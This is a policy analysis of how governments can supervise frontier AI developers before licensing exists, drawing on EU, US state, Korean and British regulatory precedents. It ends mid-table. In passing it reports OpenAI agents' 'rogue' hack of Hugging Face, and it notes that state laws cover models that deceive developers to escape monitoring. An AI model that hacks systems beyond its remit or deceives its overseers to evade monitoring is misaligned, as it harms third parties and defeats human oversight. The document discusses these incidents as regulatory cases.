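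No fine or recall seems to have followed by early December. Four months is a short time for an investigation, and a Commission official had told Tech Policy Press that the office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive quoted by Help Net Security, expects more orders to fix problems than large fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

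The office could start quickly partly because it doesn't have to approve anything. Sending letters to 30 companies takes little staff time, but evaluations take far more. If each evaluation took as many people as METR's investigation of Anthropic, a unit of 36 could run nine at once and do nothing else. Under a licence duty, the office couldn't have chosen when to start evaluations.

### South Korea's grace period and Colorado's delays

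South Korea and Colorado have also passed broad AI laws without licensing developers. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, about a year after its enactment. It requires companies to label some AI-generated content and manage the risks of AI in sensitive fields, with added safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and the maximum fine is small, at 30 million won (roughly $20,000).

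The EU wrote the end of its grace period into the Act, so developers knew two years ahead when fines would become possible. South Korea's promised grace period has a minimum length but no fixed end, and officials can extend it without asking parliament. That flexibility is useful while companies are learning what a new law means, but it would be risky for a frontier licence, because a government that wanted to please its AI companies could keep extending the period without having to defend the decision in a vote.

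Colorado kept changing the law itself. Its AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, would have required companies from February 2026 to take reasonable care that AI systems did not discriminate in decisions such as hiring and lending. When Polis signed the law, he had doubts about it and asked legislators to improve it before that date. They failed to agree on how, and in August 2025 they moved the start to 30 June 2026. President Trump singled out the law for criticism in an executive order that December, and in 2026 Colorado's legislators took up a narrower replacement that would start in January 2027.

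Colorado's law missed its original start date mainly because the state had enacted duties that its own governor wanted to change, with almost 21 months in which to change them. Companies that opposed the law therefore had good reason to keep fighting it until the last week. An unready regulator was not the main reason, since the state's attorney general, who was to enforce the law, had an office and a staff throughout. A frontier licensing law passed with its hardest questions left for later could also miss its start date, even if the regulator were ready on time.

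## Supervising companies before licences can be issued

Before it can issue licences, a government can supervise frontier developers with measures that don't require officials to approve anything first, like the duties in Colorado's law. These measures range in severity from a register to a power to shut a model down. Three US states have already enacted some of the lighter ones.

### Registers and published safety frameworks

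A register lists the companies that train frontier models, their owners and their emergency contacts, but it contains nothing about whether a model is dangerous. To start one, the government needs a form, somewhere to send it and a clerk to keep the list.

New York will open a register of large frontier developers on 1 January 2027. Under the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The developer files the statement, which names its main owners and three contacts, with an office in the state's financial regulator. Companies share the office's costs. Illinois's emergency management agency will start a similar register on the same day under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence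 Safety Measures Act*.

Like the disclosure statement in the FRONTIER Act, both depend on a form that the agency must supply. If New York's form were 90 days late, a developer could in theory owe

90 days × $1,000 a day = $90,000

That is trivial for a company of this size, and the office has to hold a hearing before it fines anyone. Discovering through a register that an agency isn't ready therefore does little harm.

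California, New York and Illinois also require large developers to publish a safety framework. The framework explains how the company looks for dangerous capabilities, protects its model weights, decides whether to release a model and manages the risks of using it in-house. This requires hardly any government administration, because the company writes and publishes the document and the state's attorney general can sue over false statements. California's law, SB 53, has required frameworks since 1 January 2026.

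| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Who receives reports | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Register of large developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
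| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| First official summary of incidents | Due 1 January 2027 | Due from 1 January 2028 | Due by 1 January 2029 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, since developers sell the same models everywhere.

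The main weakness of a framework is that the company chooses its own promises. It must keep them, but no official approves them first, so a company can limit its obligations by promising little. The penalty for a first violation is also small, at most 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), argues that California's early choices, including how detailed companies' frameworks must be, will affect how it manages risks for years. A legislature planning a licence should probably ask for detail from the start, such as the test result at which a company would hold a model back. The regulator could then compare companies' answers when it writes its standards.

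### Incident reports

To handle incident reports, the government needs a secure inbox, a clear definition of an incident and staff who read the reports, including at weekends. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, links to a portal that takes confidential reports from developers and the public. Large developers also use the portal to send summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from the models they use in-house.

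How a law defines a reportable incident matters more than the portal for reporting it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, but California officials said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law covers incidents involving death, injury or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk" (quoted in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, Jefferson Public Radio, 2026). New York and Illinois likewise count a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. They also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk, so a similar hack would probably go unreported there too.

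Experts advising Governor Gavin Newsom recommended in November that California cover more incidents and cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants developers to be required to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. That would help because a company can only report incidents it has noticed, whatever the deadline.

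It is hard to judge how well California's system has worked. The public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests, as CalMatters (2025) explained before the law took effect, and the first official summary is not due until January. After 11 months, outsiders do not know how many reports the state has received or whether it has acted on any.

### Notice before training or release

Officials get little warning of a new model under any of the three state laws. A developer has to publish a transparency report about the model, but can wait until its release to do so. A notice duty would require the developer to tell the government earlier, perhaps 30 days before a release and before any training run above a set amount of compute.

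The federal government once introduced something similar quickly. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect information from developers about their training plans, the security of their model weights and the results of their safety tests. The department began requiring reports by late January 2024, about three months later, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so it offers little evidence of how officials would have used the reports over time.

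A notice duty needs a threshold that a company can calculate before training starts, since nobody can measure the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet. It also needs only a few officials with secure computers, because even 40 releases a year would bring fewer than one release notice a week. Officials who object to what a notice describes can ask questions or warn the public, but they need another power to stop the company from going ahead.

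### Evaluators inside the companies

Government testers may not be ready during the start-up gap, but some private testers already work inside the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

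OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI models. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication.

These arrangements could reveal far more than a published framework, because the assessors can see how a company behaves between releases. But embedded assessors have less power than the bank examiners they are compared to, who are public officials with a legal right to be inside a bank and whose agency can order it to change. The assessors are there by agreement and can only report what they find. When METR investigated Anthropic's research speed, the company redacted the most important evidence, so the right to publish may be least useful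 for the most important findings.

Evaluators also depend on the companies for future work. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reported. Newsom's experts suggested that state officials might assign evaluators to companies, and that the state should license evaluators and be able to revoke their licences.

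A legislature could turn these voluntary arrangements into a temporary duty without accrediting anyone first. The law would require each frontier developer to admit at least one outside evaluator from a short official list. The company could not veto the evaluator's report, and the government would receive an unredacted copy. On the first day the government would need the list, confidentiality rules and an official cleared to read the reports. The main limit would be the supply of evaluators, since ten companies with six each would need 60.

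Illinois shows why the unredacted copy matters. Developers' annual auditors there will have access to all the materials they reasonably need, and neither auditor nor developer may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer sends the state a redacted report, and no state body has an explicit right to the full version, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law exempts unredacted reports "in the possession of" state officials from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some of them, though it doesn't say how.

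The audits also check only whether a company has met the law's requirements on frameworks and reports, so a company that fully followed a weak framework could pass.

### Emergency powers for a minister

Incident reports and evaluators are of limited use if nobody can act on an alarming result. A temporary power could let a minister or other named official order a company to stop training, withdraw a model or restrict access to it.

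Newsom's experts recommended such a power for California, which would apply when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Developers of large systems would also have to show that they can shut their models down. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) sets out the proposals, which would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor. The proposals are not law, and legislators do not return to Sacramento until 7 December.

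In Britain, the Tony Blair Institute suggested a milder version in 2024. Until a regulator existed, ministers could use evidence from the government's AI institute to penalise companies that broke binding safety rules. The think tank noted some precedent for this but warned against politicising enforcement.

Before an emergency, the official must have technical advisers who can assess a report within hours, a written test for when to act, and a phone number that somebody at the company will answer at night. New York's register will supply that number, because it collects a second and third contact in case the first is unavailable. The statute should also make orders expire quickly and give the company a prompt hearing, as the emergency clause in the FRONTIER Act would.

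Even under a well-designed power, an order cannot recall published weights, and officials may not learn about a dangerous model in time. A minister facing an election might also use the power against a company that had criticised the government, or spare one that employs many voters. These risks are a reason to keep the power for emergencies and not use it in place of routine approval.

### What existing US law allows

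A US administration could start some supervision before Congress passes legislation. LawAI reviewed the federal powers that might help and concluded that they could not support a complete licensing system.

The most useful statute is probably the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. Biden's reporting order appears to have relied on it. Critics said the Act was about production and could not support restrictions on AI. LawAI found such objections dubious, but noted that open-ended reporting was unusual because earlier surveys had each covered an industry at a single point in time. The Act was due to expire in September 2025, so officials would first have to check which parts Congress has kept in force.

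Another section of the same Act protects companies from antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the president has approved. Frontier developers could use it to agree on common tests or a slower pace of training. A more aggressive reading of the Act would let the government allocate scarce chips only to developers that met safety conditions, which would amount to a partial licence. LawAI considered this use unlikely because no administration had used the allocation power since the Cold War.

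Export controls can require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad or shows it to foreign nationals in the United States. The government used these controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two models. But the controls generally don't cover software that a company has made public, so they are poorly suited to controlling openly released weights.

Consumer protection law lets officials act after something has gone wrong. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for deceptive practices, which might include publishing a safety framework and then ignoring it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used the state's version on 16 November 2026, when he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). His office had earlier subpoenaed the company as part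 of a wider inquiry (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

*California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta is asking the court to penalise OpenAI and make it change its business practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A general law written long before frontier models gave officials a way to respond to an incident that fell below the specialised law's threshold. But the suit came almost four months after the hack, and a judgment could take years.

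### Britain's interim authority for fertility clinics

Britain supervised fertility clinics for six years before it had a licensing statute. In 1984 a government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a statutory authority to license in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and research on human embryos. In 1985 the Medical Research Council, which funds research with public money, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up their own Voluntary Licensing Authority.

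The authority wrote guidelines, inspected clinics and laboratories, and published the names of those it approved. It did not allow researchers to keep embryos alive beyond 14 days, and it limited how many embryos doctors could place in a woman at once, because multiple pregnancies are dangerous.

The authority's licences had no legal force. A clinic could refuse an inspection, or lose its approval, and still treat patients lawfully. In the late 1980s the authority withdrew approval from a private clinic in London in a dispute over the limit on embryos, but had no power to close it.

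It did have some informal influence. The Medical Research Council could withhold grants, and doctors cared about their standing with the Royal College. Researchers also feared a ban on embryo research, which would have been worse for them than inspections. In February 1985 MPs had voted by 238 to 66 in favour of a bill to impose one. The bill ran out of time, but another might have passed if the field had looked out of control.

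In 1989 the organisation renamed itself the Interim Licensing Authority, a name suggesting it was still waiting for Parliament to legislate. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law in November 1990. Its licence duty began on 1 August 1991, making it a crime to create an embryo outside the human body without a licence.

The new statutory authority started with guidelines it could adapt and clinics that were used to inspections. Its first code of practice kept a limit of three embryos. It did not inherit valid licences, so clinics had to apply again. It also had to license clinics that offered only donor insemination, which the interim body had not covered. The authority had about nine months to start up, which would have been very tight without the previous six years of practice.

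Governments and evaluators could copy part of this for frontier AI. They could agree on guidelines now, inspect companies that consent and publish the results, and the regulator could later take over the guidelines and some of the staff. The informal pressure might be weaker, because a frontier developer does not depend on research grants and could lose a lot of money by waiting for approval. Using the word "licence" for a voluntary scheme would be a mistake, since customers might think it had legal backing.

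### The risk that interim measures become permanent

Some supporters of licensing fear that an interim scheme will remove the pressure to introduce licences. Once companies are filing reports, a government can say it has dealt with the problem, and companies can argue that a licence would only add costs.

California offers some support for this fear. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required the largest developers to have outside audits and a way to shut their models down. SB 53, the transparency law he signed a year later, was a compromise, according to Jefferson Public Radio. In September 2026, however, he ordered agencies to prepare recommendations on both audits and shutdown mechanisms. The weaker law did not prevent a stronger proposal, but the politics changed because of the hacks, and SB 53's reporting rules had missed the best-known one.

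British experience is mixed as well. A statute replaced the fertility authority, but only after six years. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, was meant to become independent but never did, which the Tony Blair Institute says made it less effective.

There is also a credible argument for keeping the lighter measures. AEI calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. If embedded evaluators and good incident reports controlled the risks, a legislature might reasonably decide that it did not need licences. It should make that decision openly and on the evidence, rather than postpone the licence duty indefinitely.

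The surest protection is to put the licence duty and its start date in the same statute as the interim measures, so that companies that prefer the interim scheme have to persuade legislators to change the law. An expiry date can also help, but if the regulator is late, a fixed date could end the old supervision before the new one starts. It is safer for each company's interim duties to end when the regulator decides its application. Incident reports and the register should continue after that, since a licensed company can still have accidents.

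The interim rules can also give developers a reason to want the permanent system. Many fertility researchers supported a statute because it would protect their work from a ban. A frontier developer might likewise support licensing if the interim rules included frequent reports, a resident evaluator and a minister's shutdown power, and some of these were relaxed once it held a licence.

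## Giving existing developers interim permission

A developer that already has customers when the licence duty begins needs a lawful way to keep operating until the regulator decides its application. Interim permission gives it temporary legal authority to do so, which it usually keeps only if it applies for a full licence by a deadline. Britain's financial regulator has used this arrangement for tens of thousands of firms, so there are good records of how long they waited and how many were approved.

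### From cut-off date to decision

On 1 April 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) took over the licensing of British lenders, credit brokers and debt collectors from the Office of Fair Trading. The draft *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Regulated Activities) (Amendment) (No.2) Order 2013* (2013) set out how existing firms could continue. To qualify, a firm had to hold a licence from the old regulator immediately before that date, tell the FCA during a seven-month period before the transfer that it wanted interim permission, and pay a fee. The FCA could exclude a firm that it thought was not carrying on the licensed business.

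A frontier AI law has no earlier licences to rely on, so it needs another way to decide who counts as an existing developer. Interim permission could cover any developer that, on a cut-off date, had a frontier model in public use or had completed a training run above the compute threshold. Setting the date just before the bill's publication would prevent a rush to qualify, but a company that reached the frontier a month later would have to wait for a full licence while its competitors kept operating.

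After registering for interim permission, each credit firm had a three-month window in which to apply for full permission. If it missed the window, its interim permission ended. If it applied in time, that permission lasted until the FCA granted or refused the application or the firm withdrew it.

In the meantime the firm could do whatever its old licence had covered. It could not add new activities or take legal responsibility for other firms' credit business, and its customers could not use the compensation scheme for failed financial firms. The FCA could cancel the permission or add conditions to it without first making sure that the firm met the standards for full permission. A frontier regulator would need the same power. Otherwise it could not, for example, make a developer tighten its security until it had finished the assessment it had no time to do.

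Some laws instead give interim permission a fixed expiry date. A company without a licence by that date must stop, even if the regulator caused the delay. Permission that lasts until the regulator decides on the application protects companies from such delays, but the public has to rely on lighter supervision for as long as the decision takes.

### Fifty thousand credit firms

Just under 50,000 firms registered for interim permission, according to the FCA's *Consumer Credit* (2015). The FCA spread them over 17 overlapping windows, and the last closed on 31 March 2016. It called in the riskiest sectors early, including debt management firms and high-cost short-term lenders. It also put some simpler businesses in each window to keep the workload even.

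By the end of 2015, the application windows had closed for 40,603 firms. About 21,500 had applied in time, and roughly 5,800 had arranged to work under another firm's authorisation (FCA, *Data Bulletin Supplement*, 2016). Nearly a third, about 12,900, dropped out. This probably did less harm than it might seem, because many firms, as the FCA knew, had never used their old licences.

The FCA rarely refused a firm that applied in its application window. By then it had decided 17,894 of these applications and refused eight, while 464 firms had withdrawn. Some of the firms that withdrew would probably have been refused otherwise, since the FCA gave a firm several chances to respond before refusing it, and the firm could withdraw at that point.

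Waiting times grew as harder cases accumulated. A full application took just under 20 weeks on average in the first year and 27 weeks in the last quarter of 2015. By the end of March 2016, the FCA had received nearly 37,000 applications, including those from new firms, and it later reported closing 87% of them. About 200 had been open for more than a year. Existing firms in the queue kept trading. If their interim permission had expired on a fixed date at the end of March, the FCA's delay would have forced them to stop. The FCA gave priority to new entrants, who could not trade while they waited.

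### The crypto deadline that moved

A fixed expiry date caused more trouble when the FCA began registering cryptoasset firms. Britain brought these firms under its money-laundering rules on 10 January 2020. Existing firms had a year to register, while new ones had to register before opening. During 2020 the FCA received 191 applications and approved four, according to its *Information on registration applications under 5MLD for the use of cryptoassets* (2022).

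The FCA set up a temporary register that December, a few weeks before the remaining firms would have had to close. A firm that had applied by 15 December could trade until 9 July 2021. Existing firms that had not applied had to return their customers' assets and stop trading by 10 January. The FCA attributed the backlog to the complexity and standard of the applications and to the pandemic, which had restricted its visits to firms.

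The FCA then moved the end date for temporary registration to 31 March 2022, because many firms did not meet the standards and an unprecedented number were withdrawing (*Temporary Registration Regime extended for cryptoasset businesses*). At the time of the extension, 90 firms were on the temporary register and only five had full registration, according to FinTech Futures' *FCA*.

By 24 March 2022 the temporary register was down to 16 firms, according to a parliamentary answer from HM Treasury (2022). It closed on 1 April except for firms that strictly needed more time, for instance to appeal or wind down (Regulation Tomorrow's *Update on FCA temporary registration regime for cryptoasset businesses*, 2022). CoinDesk (2022) counted five firms still on it a week later, including the payments company Revolut.

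| Outcome of applications | Consumer credit, to 31 December 2015 | Crypto, to 10 May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 32,070 | 273 |
| Approved | 24,865 | 35 |
| Withdrawn by the firm | 1,408 | 139 |
| Rejected as incomplete | Not listed | 21 |
| Refused | 40 | 4 |
| Still open | 5,757 | 74 |
| Approved, as a share of closed cases | 94% | 18% |

The table covers every applicant, including new firms that never had interim permission. Some crypto firms also withdrew because they turned out not to need registration, or planned to apply again. Even so, a minimum can be worked out for the temporary register alone. It had held 106 firms. If all 35 approvals went to them and five were still on the list, then at least

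106 − 35 − 5 = 66

had left it without full registration. Many of these had traded for months with the regulator's leave and never went on to meet its standards, or at least never showed that they did.

No licensing authority has examined frontier developers before. In this respect they are more like the crypto firms than the credit firms, so a legislature should not assume that nearly all of them will pass. The 18% is not a forecast for AI, however, because frontier developers have far more money and staff to prepare an application than the crypto firms had.

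The EU gave its crypto firms a longer transition under the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA). A firm operating lawfully before 30 December 2024 could continue until 1 July 2026, or until an authority granted or refused its application, according to Digital Watch's *Unlicensed crypto exchanges to be barred from EU under MiCA rules*. PayTechLaw's *They are not kidding* explains that member states could choose whether to offer this transition but could not extend it past that July date.

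The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) treated the 1 July deadline as final. Its *Statement on the end of transitional periods under MiCA* (2026), published in April, required every firm still without authorisation to have carried out a wind-down plan by then. On 23 June, ESMA (2026) warned that significant providers might miss the deadline and told unauthorised firms to stop taking new clients immediately. Everyone had 18 months' notice, yet a week before the deadline some large providers' customers still could not tell whether the service would survive. A frontier law should require developers to submit a wind-down plan with their application, when they still expect to pass and have time to write a good one.

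### Provisional for years

An interim permission with no expiry date can also last too long. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required swap dealers to register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Swaps are contracts in which two parties exchange payments, such as fixed interest for variable interest. The CFTC's *Registration of Swap Dealers and Major Swap Participants* (2012) set up the registration process before the agency had finished the rules dealers would have to meet. The law firm Davis Polk pointed out that dealers therefore had to register provisionally without knowing what permanent registration would require.

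Units of JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Barclays were among the first provisionally registered swap dealers, according to Treasury & Risk's *Banks Register as Swap Dealers* (2013). In 2015 the CFTC was still excusing provisionally registered dealers from certain rules (DerivSource). WilmerHale's *Update on NFA's Swap Dealer Examinations and Upcoming Priorities* (2016) reported that regulators thought firms had had enough time to comply fully, nearly four years after the first registrations. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) still included provisional status.

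This did less harm than it could have, because provisional dealers still had to follow the CFTC's rules. A dealer that could not show that it complied with one of them had to withdraw its application and take on no new swap business. But frontier AI would be especially prone to the same drift. Each new generation of models would give the regulator a legitimate reason to revise its standards before making a final decision, and developers that could keep operating under interim permission would have little reason to complain.

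Congress had gone to the other extreme with radio in the 1920s, keeping interim permission short. In July 1926 it became clear that the Commerce Department had no power to withhold licences or allocate frequencies, according to the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *February 1927*. Congress responded that December with a resolution, preserved in the U.S. Code, that limited broadcasting licences to 90 days until it could pass a proper law. The *Radio Act of 1927*, passed the following February, shielded holders of old licences from penalties for only 60 days and made clear that a new licence gave a station no rights beyond its terms.

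The new Federal Radio Commission kept stations on the air with temporary permits, then replaced these with new licences from 15 June 1927, 16 weeks after enactment (Federal Radio Commission, 1927). It moved this quickly by postponing most of the hard decisions. It did not tell 164 stations to show that they served the public interest or lose their licences until 1928. The Federal Radio Commission's *Annual Report* (1928) covers the hearings and lawsuits that followed.

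The Commission could also close a whole class of station. It extended the licences of portable stations, which moved from town to town, until 1 July 1928 and then refused to renew them. One owner protested and got a hearing, but lost in *Carrell v. Federal Radio Commission*. Since American courts give companies already in business more protection, a frontier law should likewise state that interim permission creates no right to a full licence.

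Very short licences would suit AI less well. Ten developers on 90-day licences would need about 40 renewals a year, and each renewal would take staff away from decisions on full licences. The regulator could automatically renew the licence of any developer that had filed its reports, but such a licence would differ little from a permission with reporting conditions.

### Britain's second attempt with crypto

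Britain is replacing its crypto registration with full licensing, and this time applications opened well before the duty to hold a licence begins. The FCA's page *What you need to do when preparing for the new cryptoasset regulatory regime* gives an application window of 30 September 2026 to 28 February 2027 and a start date of 25 October 2027 for the duty. On 10 November, Mayer Brown's *UK Cryptoasset Regime* (2026) gave the same dates.

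A frontier law would need a similar order of steps. Ministers made the regulations in February 2026. The FCA published its final rules in June, three months before it began accepting applications. A firm that applied on the last day of the window would still have 34 weeks before the duty starts, seven more than the average full credit application took in late 2015. The FCA expects to decide every application filed in the window before the duty begins.

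If the FCA's decision is late, a firm that applied in the window can continue operating and even take on new business. The permission also covers a firm that the FCA has refused but that can still appeal. It lasts until a final decision, or until two years after the duty begins if that comes first. A firm's existing registration under the money-laundering rules does not become a licence.

Firms that apply late, or are refused and have no appeal left, may do only what is necessary to carry out existing customer contracts, for up to two years. They must tell those customers that the FCA has not authorised them. The FCA can put a firm that is still appealing under the same restriction if this is necessary to protect consumers. This is a sensible way to treat refusal, because customers don't lose their service overnight and the FCA can stop a firm from using an appeal to keep growing.

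The scheme has not yet been tested, since nobody will know until late 2027 how many applications the FCA decided in time. It depends on having 20 months between the regulations and the start of the licence duty. A legislature that wants a frontier licence within a year could keep the same sequence, but it would have to shorten each step and would probably rely much more on interim permission.

### Ten developers instead of fifty thousand firms

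A frontier regulator with about ten applicants could manage with a single application window. Officials could meet every company before the window opened and return incomplete applications within days. Decisions could still be slow, because even 20 cases can take years if there are too few assessors.

Each application would also be harder to assess than a lender's, because the applicant may replace its main model while officials are still testing it. A developer could prolong its interim permission by changing the application every few weeks. The regulator should fix the list of models under review on the day the application is complete. Later changes would go into a separate application and would not extend the permission.

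The order of decisions could matter as much as the waiting time. If interim permission limits what a developer may train, the first company to receive a full licence can start a larger training run while its competitors are still waiting. The FCA could decide credit firms' applications in turn without this problem because interim permission let the firms do nearly everything they had done before. A frontier AI regulator could avoid most of the problem by announcing its first group of decisions on the same day.

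Refusing a licence would be harder with so few developers. When the FCA refused a credit broker, customers had thousands of others to choose from. If a frontier regulator refused one of ten developers, it could interrupt the work of hospitals, banks and software companies that had built products on that developer's models. Knowing this, officials might keep extending the interim permission of a company they thought too important to close or, worse still, grant it a licence it didn't deserve.

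A regulator is more likely to use its power to refuse an application if it can refuse only part of it. It could approve a developer's older models and refuse the newest one, or let the company serve existing customers for six months but take no new ones. If the danger is severe, the regulator must be able to stop the service at once, even if customers lose out. It also needs powers that continue after a refusal. A lender that loses its licence can stop lending, but an AI developer still has the weights of a dangerous model and must keep them secure or destroy them.

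Interim permission that lasts until the regulator decides on a licence, up to a fixed limit, seems better than permission with no limit or with only a fixed end date. A two-year limit is too generous for frontier AI, because several generations of models could be released and replaced in that time. One year from the start of the licence duty would be more reasonable. The regulator could extend the limit once for a named developer if it published its reasons and showed that the delay was not the developer's fault.

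### What the permission should require

The conditions have to be simple enough for a new regulator to check. Most reporting duties, including incident reports and access for an outside evaluator, can come from the interim measures in place. The permission should also require a monthly statement of the developer's training runs and its most capable models, including those it uses only in-house. Officials could then see whether the company they are assessing has changed.

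Security is a more urgent condition, since the regulator cannot undo the theft of a model. The regulator could require developers to have two employees separately approve any copying of the weights, to log every copy, and to have outside hackers test their security within 90 days. An inspector can check all three without resolving disputes about how to measure a model's dangers.

The most contentious condition would be a limit on larger training runs. Without one, a developer could use the interim period to build a model far more dangerous than any in its application. In this invented example, developer A's largest run before the cut-off date used 6 × 10^26 operations and developer B's used 2 × 10^26.

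| Limit during the interim period | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the company's own largest run | 12 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 |
| The same ceiling for everyone | 12 × 10^26 | 12 × 10^26 |

A limit based on each company's own record would protect A's lead by law. A common ceiling would let B catch up, but it would also let B train a model with six times as much compute as it has ever used. The common ceiling is probably better if it is set close to A's largest run, because A has already shown roughly what a model of that size can do. This argument would not work well for a ceiling of twice that run.

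Any such limit should count all the compute used to train a model, including later training of an old one, or a developer could divide a large run into several small ones. Even then, the limit would miss small but capable models such as o1-mini. It would also act as a partial pause on AI development for as long as the regulator is delayed. Some supporters of licensing would welcome that, but a legislature that wants a pause should vote for one rather than rely on regulatory delay.

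The permission should also not be transferable. The Federal Radio Commission had to deal with speculation in radio stations in its first months, and a company could similarly buy a struggling AI developer just to get its interim permission. A buyer that did not qualify on the cut-off date should have to apply for its own licence.

### Whether a temporary permission looks like approval

One objection to interim permission is that the public will mistake it for official approval. The FCA warned that being on its temporary crypto register did not mean the FCA had carried out "fit and proper checks" (quoted in WealthBriefing's *AML Crypto-Asset Registration Takes Another Step In The UK*).

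The FCA's advice to consumers weakened that warning. The FCA told them to check whether their firm was fully registered or on the temporary list, and to withdraw their money if it was on neither and had no other right to operate. A customer who followed this advice could reasonably conclude that a firm on the temporary list was safer than one that was not. That was true in the narrow sense that the listed firm was operating legally, but at least 66 of the 106 firms on the list left it without full registration.

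Business customers may misread an AI developer's permission in the same way. A hospital might ask only whether a supplier is "permitted", and an insurer might offer better terms to a company on the official list. A developer sued after an accident might argue that the government had allowed it to operate.

Legislators can reduce these risks by calling the status "application pending", forbidding developers to use it in advertising, and providing that it is no defence in a lawsuit. The public list could show the date of each application and which tests the regulator has completed, if any. These measures would help professional buyers more than ordinary users, who will probably never look at the list.

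The objection is a good reason to keep interim permission short, but not to do without it. Without it, officials would probably let some models run illegally, which would be a much vaguer kind of approval. Customers are also more likely to believe the warning on a temporary list in its third month than in its fourth year, when they can fairly assume that a regulator with serious doubts would have acted.

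## Exempting models that already exist

Interim permission gives an existing developer time to apply for a licence, whereas grandfathering exempts companies or products that existed before a cut-off date from needing one. US regulators have grandfathered medical devices and, less deliberately, e-cigarettes. In both cases, risky products stayed on sale without full review for years longer than Congress or the courts intended.

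### Why legislators grant exemptions

The usual reason for exempting existing models is fairness. A developer that trained a model lawfully spent money expecting to sell the result, and a new licence duty changes the terms afterwards. This argument is much stronger for a model released the week before the cut-off date than for one that has been on sale for a year, which has probably already earned most of what it ever will. But the newer model is also likely to be the developer's most capable, and the one a regulator most needs to examine.

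An exemption also shortens the first queue. The invented regulator with 30 assessors could decide 32 cases a year, 24 of them new, so it needed two and a half years to clear 20 existing models. If the law exempted the 12 oldest, the regulator could clear the other eight in

8 ÷ (32 − 24) = 1 year

Legislators may also exempt existing models to avoid lawsuits. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) identifies three sources of legal risk for US limits on AI models (the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment) and advises lawmakers to plan for challenges. A company whose lawful product suddenly became illegal would be a sympathetic plaintiff, and an exemption leaves it little reason to sue. The company also has less reason to lobby against the bill, and may even support a rule that burdens only its future rivals.

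Those rivals would struggle to overturn the exemption in court. In 1972 New Orleans banned pushcart food sellers from its French Quarter but exempted those who had worked there for at least eight years, and two sellers qualified. A competitor who had worked there for only two years sued and lost in *New Orleans v. Dukes* (1976). The Supreme Court accepted that a city may phase out a trade gradually and protect the longest-established businesses. Legislators therefore have to decide for themselves how much advantage to give incumbents.

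### Medical devices: 43 years on the easier route

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 created two main ways to get a device onto the US market. High-risk devices, such as pacemakers and replacement heart valves, were supposed to need full approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually with clinical data. For lower-risk devices, manufacturers normally only had to show that their product was substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.

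Congress let high-risk device types that were on sale before 28 May 1976 use the easier route until the FDA wrote a rule for each type. New devices equivalent to the old ones could use it too, so the exemption kept admitting new products. According to GAO's *Medical Devices* (2009), a device submitted in 2008 might be compared with the twentieth version of something sold before 1976.

By the late 1980s the FDA had not acted on many of these types. In 1990 Congress told it to decide by December 1995 whether each type belonged in the high-risk class. The FDA sorted 117 types into groups in 1994, and GAO checked their status as of October 2008.

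| FDA's view of the device types in 1994 | Types | Moved to a lower-risk class | Now need full approval | Still on the easier route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
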